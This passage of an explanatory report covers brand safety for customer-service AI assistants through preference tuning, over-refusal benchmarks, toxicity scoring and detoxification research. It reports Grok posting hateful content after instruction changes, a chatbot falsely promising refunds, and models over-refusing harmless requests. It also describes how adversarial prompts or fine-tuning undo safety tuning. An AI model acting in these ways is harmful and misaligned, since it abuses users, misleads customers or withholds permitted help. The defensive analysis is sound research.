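According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to match the hateful posts in a thread instead of responding responsibly or declining to respond. The last two instructions could come from an ordinary brand-voice brief.

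xAI also said that the cause was independent of the underlying language model, in a passage quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). This is only partly convincing. The instructions may have triggered the posts, but another model might have followed them without praising Hitler. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, concluded that Grok's training probably contributed. There was also another suspect instruction. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) points to an update from the previous weekend, which told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

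Preference tuning might have limited the damage if the pairs had included hateful threads and badly written instructions, and the preferred replies had refused to join in. Pairs built only from hostile user messages would probably have helped less, because part of the pressure came from xAI's own instructions. Nobody can be sure without giving the same instructions to a differently tuned model.

### Building pairs for hostile prompts

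OpenAI's brand-voice pairs started from ordinary customer questions, which would teach an assistant little about handling abuse. A pair for a hostile prompt needs a provocation, a calm and useful reply, and a reply that is abusive or gives in. The shop could use pairs like these:

| Customer's message | Preferred reply | Dispreferred reply |
|---|---|---|
| "Where's my jacket, you useless robot?" | "I'm sorry it's late. What's your order number?" | "Try reading your emails." |
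| "Write a poem about how awful this shop is." | "I'd rather not, but I can help you make a complaint." | A poem insulting the shop |
| "Who should I vote for?" | "I can't advise on that, but I can help with orders." | The name of a party |
| "Refund me or I'll leave a one-star review." | "I can't approve that, but I can ask a manager to look at it." | "Of course! I've approved a full refund." |
| "How do I kill the moths in my wool coat?" | Advice on cleaning and storing wool | "I can't help with killing." |
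| "Can I shoot a wedding in these shoes?" | Advice on shoes for a photographer | "I can't discuss shooting." |

If every angry message in the data had a refusal as its preferred reply, the model could learn to refuse whenever a customer was angry. The question about the late jacket guards against this because its preferred reply helps the customer. The questions about moths and weddings guard against over-refusal, where a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. When the preferred reply is a refusal, the other reply complies, because Razin and colleagues found that training on pairs of two refusals can make a model refuse less often.

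Developers can generate many of these replies automatically. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) uses the original model's reply to a prompt as the dispreferred one and a safer model's reply as the preferred one. DPO alone made the model safer but worsened its writing, while SFT alone kept the writing fluent but improved safety only a little. SFT followed by DPO made the model safer and kept its writing fluent. A shop would still need to check the safer model's replies, because that model would not know the shop's returns policy.

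### Early training against adversarial users

No published controlled study appears to measure brand safety itself. Researchers have measured how often models give harmful replies to adversarial users and, more recently, how often they refuse harmless requests. This work is more relevant to insults than to political statements, criticism of the deployer or unauthorised refunds.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes two sets of comparisons collected at Anthropic. In the first, workers asked a model for help with ordinary tasks and chose the better of two replies. In the second, they tried to provoke toxic replies or get help with harmful plans, and chose the worse reply. The conversations in the second set deteriorated as they went on, which Bai and colleagues admit is probably not ideal for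 teaching good behaviour. Training on them would expose a model to many bad replies but few examples of an assistant handling a provocation well.

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted sharply. If a user asks for help planning a bank robbery, for example, the more helpful reply is the more harmful one. Reward models trained mainly on comparisons for one goal did much worse than chance on comparisons for the other. Reward models trained on both sets could learn when to favor helping and when to favor refusing. Assistants trained with these reward models were very helpful, and much less harmful than assistants trained for helpfulness alone.

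Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) started with assistants trained only on human judgments of helpfulness. It then trained them to be harmless using judgments from a model guided by written principles, instead of human judgments. A company could write its brand rules in the same form, although the paper's principles concern harm.

The early study closest to a company's needs is *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022), which trained Sparrow, a DeepMind assistant, to follow 23 rules. Some prohibited threats and stereotypes, and one prohibited financial advice, the kind of rule a bank might set. Participants saw one rule at a time, tried to make the assistant break it, and judged whether they had succeeded. One reward model learned to predict these judgments, and another learned to predict which replies people preferred.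 Reinforcement learning then trained Sparrow on their combined scores.

Participants got Sparrow to break the rule in 8% of these conversations. Sparrow was much more resistant than the same underlying model given only a prompt demonstrating good behaviour, and people preferred its answers. Glaese and colleagues caution that raters sometimes disagreed about violations and that the rules would need to be expanded substantially before real use. Asking about one rule at a time would still suit brand safety, because a company could see which of its own rules the assistant breaks.

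### Harmful replies and over-refusal

A model that refuses everything never gives a harmful reply, so a low rate of harmful replies means little unless we also know how often the model refuses harmless prompts. XSTest, published in 2023, measures both with 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones that have alarming wording, such as a question about killing someone in a video game.

Safe RLHF, also from 2023, adds a second model that scores how harmful a reply is, called its cost. Training maximises the reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. An average can still hide an occasional harmful reply. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, aim to exclude such replies altogether. Their data record which reply is more helpful and whether each one is safe, and their method rearranges the pairs before running DPO:

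1. If the preferred reply is safe, the pair stays as it is.
2. If the preferred reply is unsafe and the other is safe, they swap places.
3. If both are unsafe, the pair is dropped.

In theory, this gives unsafe replies a reward of minus infinity. The rude reply to the jacket question, which had a probability of about 1% at β = 1, would then have a probability of zero, though a real model can only approach zero.

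SafeDPO also subtracts a number, Δ, from the margin when one reply is safe and the other isn't. The pair in the earlier example had a margin of 1 and a weight of 0.27. With Δ at 2, its weight would be 0.73, so training would keep widening the margin between the replies.

Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset with about 27,000 training examples. They reran Safe RLHF for comparison and used GPT-5.1 to judge the replies to XSTest. The figures are percentages.

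| Training | Harmful replies to unsafe prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 85.5 | 0 |
| DPO on helpfulness, without pairs that preferred an unsafe reply | 73.5 | 0.4 |
| DPO on harmlessness | 18.5 | 4.0 |
| Safe RLHF | 15.5 | 3.2 |
| SafeDPO | 0 | 12.4 |

SafeDPO eliminated harmful replies on this test but refused about one harmless prompt in eight. Removing the pairs that favoured unsafe replies helped much less than swapping the preferred and rejected replies in those pairs. Deleting rude examples from a shop's data may therefore not be enough to make its assistant safe.

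People also rated replies to 100 questions from the dataset's test set. They scored SafeDPO higher than SFT alone for safety (0.94 vs. 0.43) but lower for helpfulness (0.50 vs. 0.87). Some of the drop in helpfulness is intentional, because a model should not help with unsafe requests. But GPT-4 rated SafeDPO the most helpful method, possibly because it treated safety as part of helpfulness. A company that relies on an AI judge could miss this drop.

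Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, found much more over-refusal. They applied SFT to eight open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, then trained each with several preference-tuning methods on PKU-SafeRLHF. The table shows their results averaged over the eight models. HarmBench contains malicious requests, and OR-Bench, like XSTest, contains harmless ones that sound alarming. An AI judge scored helpfulness on ordinary instructions from 1 to 5.

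| Training | Harmful replies, HarmBench (%) | Refusals, XSTest (%) | Refusals, OR-Bench (%) | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.6 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| DPO | 4.8 | 25.3 | 31.7 | 3.9 |
| IPO | 26.3 | 7.1 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| SafeDPO | 5.1 | 17.7 | 20.6 | 3.2 |
| Suan | 11.6 | 7.4 | 4.0 | 4.4 |

Suan is Cherednichenko and Klypa's own method. Its loss for a pair is:

loss = −log σ(log π(preferred) − log π(dispreferred) + τ) + β × penalty

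The penalty grows as either reply's log-ratio moves away from zero. The other term quickly loses influence once the model gives the preferred reply the higher probability. In the worked example, the preferred reply's log-probability is 8 higher than the other reply's. With τ at 1, the pair's weight is about 0.0001, compared with 0.27 under DPO. Cherednichenko and Klypa argue that DPO causes over-refusal partly because it keeps training on pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

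In everyday use, the effect of these rates depends on how common each kind of message is. Suppose a shop receives 100,000 messages, of which 100 are malicious and 1,000 are harmless but sound alarming. At the HarmBench and XSTest rates, the SFT model would give 40 harmful replies and 42 unnecessary refusals. DPO would give 5 and 253, and Suan 12 and 74. The test prompts are deliberately difficult, so actual numbers should be lower, but a shop might reasonably decide that DPO's extra refusals outweigh its reduction in harmful replies.

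The comparison probably makes Suan look better than it is. Cherednichenko and Klypa chose Suan's settings using XSTest and the helpfulness test, but kept default settings for the other methods. They also used the same learning rate for SFT and preference tuning, although DPO usually needs a lower one. After DPO on harmlessness pairs from the same dataset, Kim and colleagues' model refused only 4% of XSTest's harmless prompts. The two teams used different models and selected their pairs differently, so DPO can severely increase refusals but does not always do so.

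Alami, Almansoori and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*, raised the safety score of an 11-billion-parameter Falcon model from 57.6% to 99.9%, but reduced its general ability, particularly in mathematics. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, argue that DPO's loss is poorly suited to teaching models to refuse. They train models to refuse and to unlearn harmful knowledge as separate objectives, and report that this makes the models more resistant to adversarial users.

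*The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) cites research that attributes many safety failures to overgeneralising from words or meanings. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) explains mathematically how training can cause this. An update that teaches the model to refuse a harmful prompt also makes it more likely to refuse harmless look-alikes. Training on the look-alikes paired with helpful answers counteracts this, but part of that update can also drift towards refusal. The paper's method, GOAL, removes the part of the look-alikes' update that lies along the directions associated with refusal, and leaves training on harmful prompts unchanged. A developer can add the look-alikes without using GOAL, as in the moth and wedding examples.

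### System prompts and output filters

Preference tuning is one of several ways to control an assistant. A system prompt can state the company's rules, and a filter can check each reply before the customer sees it. The table lists the trade-offs that follow from how each one works.

| Control | What it handles well | Main costs | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Rules that are specific or change often | Extra text to process with every message | Users who persuade the model to ignore a rule |
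| Preference tuning | Manner and judgment in situations like the training examples | Collecting pairs, and retraining for each new model | Unfamiliar provocations and changes in policy |
| Output filter | Recognisable abuse, whatever caused it | A check on every reply, and some wrongly blocked replies | Polite false promises and misleading omissions |

A company can change a system prompt within minutes, which can quickly alter a model's behaviour without a full update, according to Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI, quoted in Fortune (2025). The Decoder reports that in tests by The New York Times, xAI's updates, mostly simple changes to Grok's prompt, had moved its answers to the right on more than half the questions by July 11, 2025, but Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion. DPD's chatbot swore even though it could state its rule against swearing, whereas Grok's problem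 was the instructions themselves.

Sparrow's results suggest that training works better than prompting alone when users are adversarial, but they do not rule out using both. The shop could put its current returns period in the prompt and use tuning to teach the assistant to stay calm when a customer objects to it. If the period changed from 30 days to 60, the shop would then need to edit one sentence of the prompt.

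An output filter works even if both the prompt and the training have failed. During the Grok incident, xAI said it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posted, which suggests such a filter. But a hate speech filter would let through "Of course! I've approved a full refund." To catch that reply, the system would have to check it against the customer's order and the returns policy. Blocking a reply also leaves the customer without an answer, unless the system can write a better one or hand the conversation to a person.

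A company can check incoming messages too. Bai and colleagues tested a detector that flags requests unlike ordinary ones. It rejected most strange and harmful requests, even when trained on few or no harmful examples. A similar detector could help keep a shop's assistant on topic, but a customer's unusual but legitimate complaint might also trigger it.

Giving the assistant no power to approve refunds is a more reliable safeguard for the shop than any of these. The assistant could still falsely promise a refund, so the shop would need to test for that too. Both DPD and xAI blamed an update for their incidents, which is a good reason to repeat the hostile test prompts after every change to the model, its instructions or the surrounding software.

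## Measured reductions in toxicity

Toxicity has been easier to study than other brand-safety failures because researchers share a public set of test prompts and an automatic scorer. Most published reductions are drops in that scorer's ratings, so their meaning depends on what the scorer measures.

### Prompts and scores

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built the usual prompts, *RealToxicityPrompts*, from 100,000 sentences on web pages linked on Reddit, with equal numbers from four ranges of toxicity score. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half, about 12 tokens on average, as the prompt. A model continues each prompt for up to 20 tokens, typically 25 times with random sampling.

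With 25 continuations per prompt, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 48% of the non-toxic prompts and 88% of the toxic ones. GPT-3 did so for 50% and 87%. Many later studies use only a "challenge" subset of 1,199 prompts that elicit extremely toxic text. The subset makes differences between methods easier to see, but results on it are a poor guide to how often a model would be toxic in ordinary use.

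The scores come from the Perspective API, a free online service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. It gives each text a toxicity score from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Researchers usually count a text as toxic if it scores above 0.5. At that threshold, the scores matched Gehman and colleagues' judgments for 88% of 100 web documents, but only 80% of 100 texts written by GPT-2.

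Gehman and colleagues read a score as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection in which half the texts were toxic. In that collection, a score of 0.9 might mean that 90% of texts with that score are toxic. If only 5% of a company's messages are toxic, a message with the same score would have about a 32% chance of being toxic. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing two models on the same prompts than for predicting how often customers will receive toxic messages.

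### Three measures from the same scores

Suppose a model continues three prompts four times each and receives these invented scores:

| Prompt | Toxicity scores | Average | Highest | Any above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.6 | Yes |
| B | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.3 | No |
| C | 0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.8 | Yes |
| All prompts | | 0.30 | 0.57 | 67% |

The last row contains the three usual measures. Average toxicity, the mean of all the scores, is 0.30. Expected maximum toxicity, the mean of each prompt's highest score, is 0.57. Toxicity probability, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, is 67%. Some studies instead report the share of all continuations that are toxic, which here is three out of 12, or 25%.

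Toxicity probability also depends on the number of samples. If each continuation has a 1% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation is 3% in three samples and 22% in 25. Two studies can therefore report very different figures for equally toxic models.

### What the classifier gets wrong

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the Perspective API. Jigsaw's own early tests found that it scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. Later studies found that it too often flagged African-American English, LGBTQIA+ content and reclaimed slurs. It also missed hatred expressed without slurs, such as a politely worded stereotype. Errors also varied by language. One abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

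These errors can affect a model as well as its test results. If a classifier labels the preference pairs, training pushes the model away from any text the classifier rates as more toxic than it is, which could include any mention of being gay. Testing the tuned model with the same classifier would not reveal the problem, because avoiding such text would improve the model's score. Ouyang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that reducing toxicity can make a model worse at handling text from under-represented groups.

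The classifier also changed over time. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the RealToxicityPrompts collection in February 2023. The number of prompts classified as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text was the same. When they rescored the output of 37 models on a public leaderboard, one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd. One detoxification method's expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.332 to 0.236 within months of publication, although the method hadn't changed. A new method can therefore look better than an old one only because a later version of the classifier scored it.

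Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* confirms that Perspective will close after December 31, 2026, with no direct help for users moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which researchers can compare with scores from future classifiers. But the archive doesn't include scores for new models' outputs, so after the closure, anyone comparing a new method with an old one will have to score both with another classifier.

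Researchers can run Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, on their own computers, so its scores need not change without warning. However, its developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic regardless of tone or intent. Newer classifiers such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma accept a written policy, so a company could supply its own definition. Researchers would then need to publish the policy with the scores, because the results depend on its wording.

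### Results before DPO

Gehman and colleagues tested several ways to make GPT-2 less toxic without preference pairs. On non-toxic prompts, blocking a list of offensive words reduced the model's toxicity probability only from 48% to 43%, so those words were a small part of the problem. Further training on non-toxic web text reduced the probability to 23%.

PPLM, which uses a classifier to steer the model as it generates text, reduced it to 17%. That figure overstates PPLM's effect, because the researchers took only 10 samples per prompt instead of 25. They took fewer because PPLM needed 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 seconds for ordinary GPT-2.

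InstructGPT's reduction in toxic outputs, described earlier, was an early result for preference tuning. Ouyang and colleagues measured it on RealToxicityPrompts using automatic scores and human evaluation, and they call it small. Some of the reduction may come from InstructGPT's greater ability to follow instructions, since the prompts asked for respectful text.

### Steering a model to write the bad examples

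Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used PPLM in reverse to produce toxic text for DPO. They first trained a simple classifier to predict from GPT-2's internal state whether a text is toxic, using comments collected and labelled by Jigsaw. It classified 94% of the held-out comments correctly.

PPLM adjusts the model's internal state at each step to approximate multiplying the probability of each possible text by the classifier's estimate that the text is toxic. Suppose a sentence begins "My neighbour is a", and GPT-2 gives "teacher" a probability of 0.20 and "moron" 0.01. If the classifier's estimates are 0.02 and 0.90, the products are 0.004 and 0.009, so exact multiplication would make "moron" more than twice as likely as "teacher".

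To build the pairs, Lee and colleagues gave a medium-sized GPT-2 sentences from Wikipedia. The preferred continuation was the model's ordinary output, choosing the most likely token at each step. For the dispreferred continuation, they used PPLM to steer the same model towards toxicity. This produced 24,576 pairs without anyone having to write or judge abusive text. That is a practical advantage because reading highly toxic material can cause lasting psychological harm, according to Pozzobon and colleagues.

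DPO training stopped improving after about 6,000 pairs. The researchers then tested the model on the 1,199 challenge prompts and on ordinary Wikipedia text:

| Measure | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average toxicity on challenge prompts | 0.453 | 0.208 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 21.7 | 23.3 |
| Word overlap with real Wikipedia continuations (F1) | 0.193 | 0.195 |

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent, on average, to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The increase here means that the average token of Wikipedia text became about 7% less likely, a modest loss in exchange for more than halving toxicity.

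One example prompt was "You are such a piece of". The original GPT-2 continued with a swear word, while the tuned model wrote "work", followed by text about being a longtime fan of the person's work. Training on encyclopedia sentences had changed how the model continued insults, so it had learned something more general than how to write about encyclopedia topics.

Jigsaw's data and labels shaped both the classifier that steered generation of the toxic examples and the Perspective API that scored the results, so the evaluation was not fully independent. Subtracting the classifier's direction from GPT-2's internal state during generation also achieved most of DPO's reduction without preference tuning, lowering average toxicity to 0.245 at a perplexity of 23.6.

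Ordinary DPO achieved much less in two of the three toxicity tests by Amini and colleagues described earlier, perhaps because they sampled both completions normally and many pairs differed only slightly. Steering should make the two completions in a pair differ more. The two studies also used different models, prompts and settings, so this explanation is a guess.

### English pairs and 17 languages

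In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) used the same English pairs to tune six models, some multilingual and some mainly English. They tested each model in 17 languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Korean and Russian, on roughly 1,000 prompts that professionals had either translated or written to provoke toxicity in a particular culture. Each model continued each prompt 25 times.

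The table shows averages over the 17 languages. The perplexity figures come from a separate model that scored the continuations, so they measure fluency and are not comparable with Lee and colleagues' figures. Diversity is the proportion of two-word sequences that are distinct.

| Model | Toxicity probability (%) | Average toxicity | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8 → 3.9 | 0.121 → 0.028 | 18.7 → 23.7 | 0.83 → 0.81 |
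| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6 → 6.3 | 0.122 → 0.033 | 18.6 → 25.4 | 0.82 → 0.82 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2 → 14.5 | 0.139 → 0.054 | 19.1 → 21.6 | 0.81 → 0.81 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5 → 21.4 | 0.142 → 0.061 | 14.3 → 17.0 | 0.80 → 0.76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2 → 20.1 | 0.184 → 0.063 | 16.3 → 19.9 | 0.80 → 0.74 |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8 → 23.2 | 0.150 → 0.062 | 15.8 → 18.3 | 0.78 → 0.66 |

These reductions are large, given that the training examples were in only one of the 17 languages. If every prompt were equally likely to produce toxic text, the figures would imply that the chance of any single continuation being toxic fell from about 2.5% to 0.16% for mGPT and from about 4% to 0.9% for Llama 3.

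All six models became less fluent as measured by perplexity, which rose by 13% to 37%. Diversity hardly changed in the BLOOM models but fell by about 15% in Aya-23. Li and colleagues also found that a higher learning rate reduced toxicity further but made the text less fluent, so a low toxicity figure is hard to interpret without the fluency figure.

The two smallest models, mGPT and the smaller BLOOM, had two of the three largest reductions in toxicity probability, but size may not be the reason. Li and colleagues updated every parameter in these two models. For the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they trained only adapters, which are small added components that account for less than 2% of the parameters. They consider this difference in training the likely reason for the smaller drops. A company that uses adapters to tune a large model cheaply may therefore get less benefit than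 the mGPT result suggests.

In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. Li and colleagues found that tuning worked better in languages whose sentences the model could accurately match to their English translations, and mGPT had seen relatively little text in those three languages. The Perspective API's toxicity scores may also have distorted the comparison. If the API misses Hindi insults, its scores before and after tuning will both be too low, and the reduction will look smaller than it was.

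Text with a low toxicity score can also be disturbing. One Spanish prompt was a threat to kill gay people. Before tuning, mGPT continued it with an insult. After tuning, it closed the quotation and continued with a news report in which an official confirmed the deaths of "the young people". The new continuation contained no abuse, but few companies would want their assistant to write it.

Li and colleagues checked for lost ability by testing the larger BLOOM model on three general benchmarks in four languages, and no score changed by more than a point. On one benchmark, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the model had scored only 27% to 29% before tuning. Guessing would give 25%, so that test could not have shown much of a decline.

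The transfer between languages is surprising because earlier studies found that training models in English to refuse malicious requests carried over poorly to other languages, even Chinese. Avoiding abusive wording may transfer more easily than deciding when to refuse. A shop that tunes its assistant in English might reasonably expect fewer insults in Spanish, but it should test refusals separately in each language.

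### Rewrites by the model itself

Steered pairs teach a model what to avoid, but the preferred continuation is not a better version of the toxic one. Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, had each model correct its own toxic sentences. They used four instruction-tuned models, which are closer to deployed assistants than GPT-2 is. Their method works as follows:

1. The model writes freely, then picks out expressions in its own text that it judges toxic. The most frequent ones form a list of warning signs.
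2. The model continues a new prompt, and a program compares each new word with the list.
3. If a word matches, the model judges whether the whole sentence is toxic. If so, it rewrites the sentence and continues from the new version.
4. DPO treats the rewritten sentence as preferred and the original as dispreferred.

The prompts came from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, many of which express prejudice without slurs. Zhang and colleagues used 20,000 prompts for training and 4,000 for testing, and scored the models' continuations with the Perspective API. For comparison, they also trained the models on ParaDetox, a set of toxic sentences that people had rewritten to remove the toxicity. The table shows the percentage of continuations scored as toxic.

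| Model | Untuned | Tuned on ParaDetox | Tuned on its own rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 39.5 | 27.8 | 20.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 38.3 | 30.1 | 21.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 33.7 | 16.3 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 37.1 | 33.6 | 13.7 |

Self-written pairs gave the best result for every model. Part of their advantage may come from their prompts, which were drawn from ToxiGen, the dataset also used for testing, while the ParaDetox sentences came from elsewhere. On a general knowledge test, Qwen's score rose from 60.5% to 63.2%, and Llama 3.1's hardly changed. Perplexity rose from 2.1 to 4.8 for Qwen but fell from 5.4 to 4.8 for the smallest Llama.

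Tuning barely improved the worst outputs. Each tuned model still produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score above 0.90, compared with a maximum of about 0.95 before tuning. This matters for brand safety because a screenshot of one extreme reply can do more damage than many mildly rude replies.

Before tuning, Llama 3.1 labelled ToxiGen statements as toxic or harmless almost perfectly, yet nearly two-fifths of its own continuations were toxic. A model's ability to recognise toxic text is therefore poor evidence that it will avoid writing it.

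### Detoxification without training

Developers can also intervene while a model writes, without changing its parameters. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, do this by adjusting the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model. Their method, TIDE, generates a continuation and scores its toxicity. If the score is 0.5 or higher, TIDE tries small random changes to the embeddings and scores the resulting continuations. It estimates the best direction from the average of:

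(score after the change − original score) / size of the change × direction of the change

This average points towards higher toxicity, so TIDE moves the embeddings the opposite way and tries again. It stops when the score falls below 0.5, or after ten rounds. The changes are so small that the embeddings still correspond to the original words.

Saglam and Kalogerias tested TIDE with GPT-2 Large on the challenge prompts, generating three continuations per prompt with little randomness. They compared it with several other methods that work during text generation, including RAD, which uses a reward model to choose tokens, and DExperts, described below.

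| Method | Average toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.495 | 63.9 | 4.1 |
| DExperts | 0.460 | 56.2 | 4.2 |
| RAD, weakest setting reported | 0.157 | 12.0 | 5.5 |
| TIDE | 0.122 | 0.3 | 5.5 |

TIDE's 0.3% is less impressive than it looks, because the Perspective API both guided the method and scored its results. TIDE runs until the Perspective score falls below the threshold for toxicity. Average toxicity is a fairer comparison, and TIDE's is only slightly lower than RAD's. Saglam and Kalogerias also scored the results with Detoxify, and TIDE still did better than the alternatives at similar perplexity. This supports the result, but Detoxify shares Jigsaw's definition of toxicity and may share some of its errors. TIDE also took up to nine seconds, compared with about one for RAD, which would be a noticeable delay in a customer chat.

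DExperts combines the model with two helper models no larger than it, one trained on non-toxic comments and one on toxic comments. It raises the probability of tokens that are more likely under the first helper and lowers the probability of those more likely under the second. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, found that with DExperts, none of the smallest GPT-2's continuations of prompts from RealToxicityPrompts scored as toxic, but the method hardly reduced toxicity in Saglam and Kalogerias's test.

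The difference probably comes from the tests. Surana and colleagues took one continuation per prompt, did not use only the challenge subset, and sampled with much more randomness. With little randomness, the model nearly always picks its most likely token, so a method that adjusts probabilities has almost no effect unless it changes which token is most likely. They also tried ToxiGen prompts, and 98.5% of the continuations scored as safe. The true figure could be lower, because the Perspective API often misses prejudice expressed without slurs.

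These methods suit a company that cannot retrain its model, but they add work to every reply. DExperts increased the time per continuation from 0.2 to 2 seconds. DPO takes more work at the start but adds none to each reply.

### From continuing text to answering customers

In most of these experiments, a small model with no safety training completes a fragment of web text. A deployed assistant replies to complete messages, follows a system prompt, and has usually had safety training. Its rate of toxic replies to ordinary customers should be far lower than any figure in this section, so there is less room to reduce it.

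Zhang and colleagues' results are the best evidence that the method can still help after instruction tuning. But their tests had models continue prejudiced statements, which customers asking about a shop's products rarely write. The closest equivalent for a shop would be a customer asking the assistant to complete an offensive joke.

Continuation tests also do not measure usefulness, so a model that answered every insult with a pleasant but irrelevant remark would score perfectly. The toxicity studies do not include the over-refusal tests described earlier.

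Ivison and colleagues' results with Chatbot Arena suggest that preference tuning reduces toxicity only if the preference pairs favor less toxic responses. Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) report in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* that adversarial prompts can defeat the reductions from DPO and similar methods, and that further fine-tuning easily undoes them.

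A company therefore needs to test its own assistant, and rare failures require large samples. If the shop's assistant insults one customer in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one insult. A classifier can sort that many, but people should read the replies it flags and a random sample of the rest. The test messages should include some in African-American English and some that mention a customer's religion or sexuality. Comparing the replies to these messages with replies to otherwise identical ones would show whether the assistant had become less helpful to the customers whose language the classifier misjudges.

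## What changes inside the model, and how long it lasts

A company that has made its assistant less toxic will want the improvement to survive hostile users and later training. How well it survives depends partly on whether tuning removed the model's ability to write toxic text or only made such text less likely. Most research on this question examines models trained with DPO on the toxicity pairs that Lee and colleagues made by steering GPT-2.

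### How a neuron can promote toxic text

For each token, a language model keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer takes this list as input and adds to it, and the model uses the final version to choose the next token. The internal state described earlier is the residual stream at one point in this process.

Much of what the layers add comes from neurons. GPT-2 medium, the model in Lee and colleagues' study, has 24 layers with 4,096 neurons each. A neuron has two lists of numbers, or vectors, that stay the same for every text:

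1. The model multiplies the neuron's key vector by the residual stream, entry by entry, and adds up the results.
2. A function turns this total into the neuron's activation. In GPT-2, a large positive total stays almost the same, while a negative one becomes a small negative number.
3. The model multiplies the neuron's value vector by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream.

Suppose a neuron's key vector is (2, −0.5) and the residual stream is (1, 2). Their dot product is 1 and the activation is 0.84, so the neuron adds 0.84 times its value vector to the stream. If earlier layers change the stream to (0.2, 2), the dot product is −0.6 and the activation is −0.16. The neuron now has a small effect in the opposite direction, although its own vectors haven't changed.

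A value vector makes some tokens more likely and others less likely. To find the neurons that promote toxic tokens, Lee and colleagues used the classifier that had helped them write the toxic examples. It is a linear probe, which estimates whether a text is toxic by multiplying the residual stream by one fixed vector. That vector marks a direction in the stream associated with toxicity. Lee and colleagues looked for neurons whose value vectors pointed the same way and found some that promoted swear words, some sexual terms, and others words such as "hypocritical" and "arrogant". Subtracting just one of these value vectors from the final layer lowered GPT-2's average toxicity from 0.453 to 0.305.

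### Toxic neurons that stay in place

DPO more than halved GPT-2's toxicity but hardly changed its weights. Lee and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the weights before and after DPO. This measure is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Every similarity was above 0.99, including those for the toxic neurons.

The toxic neurons did activate less strongly, on average, on the challenge prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Lee and colleagues explain this by small changes in earlier layers that add up to a shift in the residual stream, much like the change from (1, 2) to (0.2, 2) above. Most of the value vectors in those layers moved in the opposite direction to this shift. They still contributed to it because most neurons have slightly negative activations at any moment, and multiplying a vector by a negative number reverses its direction.

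Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypasses rather than removes a model's capacity for toxic text. They tested this by making seven neurons linked to toxic text much more sensitive in the tuned model. Average toxicity rose from 0.208 to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, and the model still predicted Wikipedia text as well as it had before the neurons were changed.

This shows that the neurons can still make the model produce toxic text. It doesn't show that DPO reduced toxicity by making them less active, because the test made them more sensitive than they were in the original model.

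Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes were small and widespread because DPO keeps the policy close to the reference model, but they did not test this. DPO may disturb neurons more in other settings. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DPO disrupted the arrangement of a sample of neurons, and proposes a method that constrains the model's internal states to prevent this. The evidence for the disruption is a two-dimensional plot, and such plots can distort distances between neurons.

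### Small shifts across many neurons

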